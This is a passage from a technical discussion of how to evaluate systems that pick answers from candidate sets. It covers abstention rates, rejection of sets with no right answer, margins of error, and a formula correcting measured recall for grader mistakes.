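| Accuracy when a right answer is present, before withholding | 90% | 90% |
| Mean confidence when a right answer is present | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Mean confidence when none is present | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 75% |
| Good sets rejected | 0% | 10% |
| Sets without a right answer rejected | 0% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 63% | 77% |

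The two systems use the same generator and are equally good at choosing from sets that contain a right answer. They differ only in how they treat sets that may lack one. The new system looks 12 points underconfident on sets that contain a right answer, but this isn't a fault, because an unconditional score has to allow for omission unless the system can tell exactly which sets contain one.

The answer rate shows when a system looks reliable because it rarely answers, like the procedures that seldom issue a certificate or that put a warning on almost every answer set. For the same reason, evaluations have to report how often a system rejects good sets alongside how often it rejects bad ones.

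Separate rates also let a reader predict performance when recall changes. The new system answers correctly for 82% of sets that contain the right answer and incorrectly for 8%. It answers incorrectly for 40% of sets that don't contain the right answer. If recall fell to 50%, it would answer 41% of all questions correctly and 24% incorrectly, so about 63% of its answers would be right. This assumes that the rates stay the same, which is optimistic if recall fell because the questions became harder.

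A strong generator rarely omits the right answer, so testers have few omissions to study. With 300 omissions, the 60% rejection rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Korman's test had only about 80 omissions on GSM8K, which would give a margin of about 11 points. Testers can add artificial omissions to measure the rejection rate more precisely, but they should measure candidate recall on the original questions.

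### Showing that an answer is missing

All of these measurements depend on knowing which sets lack a right answer, and even face databases contain labeling errors. These errors affect the measured error rate more as a system improves. In an older NIST dataset, a few people appeared under several identities, so some searches for people who were supposedly absent produced high scores that looked like false matches but were correct. For the Microsoft algorithm, Grother and colleagues give a corrected miss rate of 0.27% alongside the raw 0.45%.

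Open questions are harder because several answers may be acceptable. For example, deleting one headache drug from a list doesn't make the other drugs wrong. Countdown puzzles can also have many solutions, but they avoid this problem because a program can check whether a given expression uses the right numbers and reaches the target. Software tests and formal proofs offer similar checks, although weak tests can pass wrong programs.

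For most other questions, a person or a language model has to grade the candidates, and small error rates add up over a large pool. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, independently of one another. The chance that it accepts at least one answer in a set of 32 different wrong answers is $1-0.98^{32}$, or 48%. The audit would then miss about 143 of the 300 omissions, and measured recall would rise from 70% to 84%. Most of the missed omissions would look like selection errors, so the team might spend its time improving the scorer when the right answer was not among the candidates.

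Graders also reject right answers with unusual wording, which makes good sets look bad. Let a be the share of sets without a right answer that the grader marks as good, and b the share of good sets that it marks as bad. If true recall is r, measured recall is

$$m = r(1-b) + (1-r)a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{m-a}{1-a-b}.$$

People can estimate a and b by checking a random sample of both kinds of set. The formula then corrects the average but doesn't identify which sets are mislabeled. If a is 10% and b is 5%, the audit's measured recall would be 69.5%, close to the true value, but 35 of the 305 sets marked as lacking a right answer would contain one. A system that answered those 35 correctly with high confidence would wrongly appear overconfident.

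Wang, Hofweber and colleagues used a language model to grade answers and checked its decisions by hand, both on the full set and on the questions they had selected by outcome. The separate check on the selected questions is important because answers marked wrong by mistake are more likely to end up in a group of apparent failures. A grader that is accurate overall can therefore be much less accurate within that group.
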